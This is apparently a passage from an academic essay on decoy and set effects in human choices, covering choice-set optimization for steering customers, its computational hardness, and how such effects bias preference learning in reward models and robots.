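Anyone who can predict set effects can also use them to steer people. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) studies how to add options to make a particular item the favourite among the original options. Adding options cannot do this if a person's choices satisfy IIA.

Set effects make it possible to promote an item by adding decoys to the set, but the right decoys can be hard to find. Suppose the promoted item has a score of 1 and its two rivals have scores of 5 and −5. Each decoy adds some amount to the promoted item's score and twice that amount to the weaker rival's. Two decoys that add 2 and 3 to the promoted item produce scores of 6, 5 and 5, so the promoted item wins. If the decoys added a total of 4 to its score, it would tie with the stronger rival, and if they added 6, it would tie with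 the weaker one. Tomlinson and Benson use this construction to prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

In a small catalogue, one can try every combination of added options. Tomlinson and Benson fitted a pairwise model to 97,009 insurance purchases among 24 policies. For each of the 276 pairs of policies, they looked for other policies to add that would make the less popular one the favourite. An exhaustive search succeeded for 252 pairs (91%). Adding one helpful policy at a time failed for 37% of those 252 pairs, but a better approximate method solved nearly all of them.

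These successes are predictions from a fitted model, and the researchers did not test them on customers. The real effects could be much smaller, given that Devine and colleagues found a change of only about 1% in wine purchases. Customers also saw different policies for reasons that the model ignores, so some of its set effects may instead be differences between customers.

The best manipulation is hard to compute, which Tomlinson and Benson find encouraging, but this is weak protection because their own approximate method works so well. They correctly argue that a company with the data and control over the options already has a lot of power over its customers, but it can learn how to use that power from a model of set effects.

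The same model can help a developer who wants to avoid influencing people. The developer could leave out sets with large predicted effects, or show opposing decoys to equal numbers of people. When Simonson's two decoy groups are weighted equally, 54.5% chose the 33-mpg car and 42.5% chose the 24-mpg car, the same order as without a decoy. Balancing decoys this way works only if the two are about equally strong. With AI answers, showing three of one kind against one of another reversed a reward model's ranking, so the developer can show equal numbers of each kind.

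Jeon and colleagues propose letting the robot choose the type of feedback it predicts will be most informative. In their tests, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. But that prediction uses the formula above, so the robot would count a choice caused by a decoy as evidence of what the person values.

A learner may do better to ask about single features before asking about overall preferences. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) studies a kitchen robot whose distance from the stove matters more when the stove is hot. Here "context" means the state of the kitchen, not the offered set, but the robot must similarly separate stable values from changing circumstances. The paper assumes that the person's priorities, such as safety over efficiency, stay fixed. The person is first asked in which of two situations the robot better respects one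 feature, such as distance from the stove, and later which situation they prefer overall. In simulations, the robot needed a tenth as many questions about overall preference as one that had learned without the feature questions.

One could test decoys in a similar way by asking students to compare the two cars on ride quality alone, with and without the third car. If those answers stayed the same while the overall choice changed, the decoy would probably be changing how much weight students give ride quality, not how good they think the ride is. The students would still have to say which weighting they endorse.
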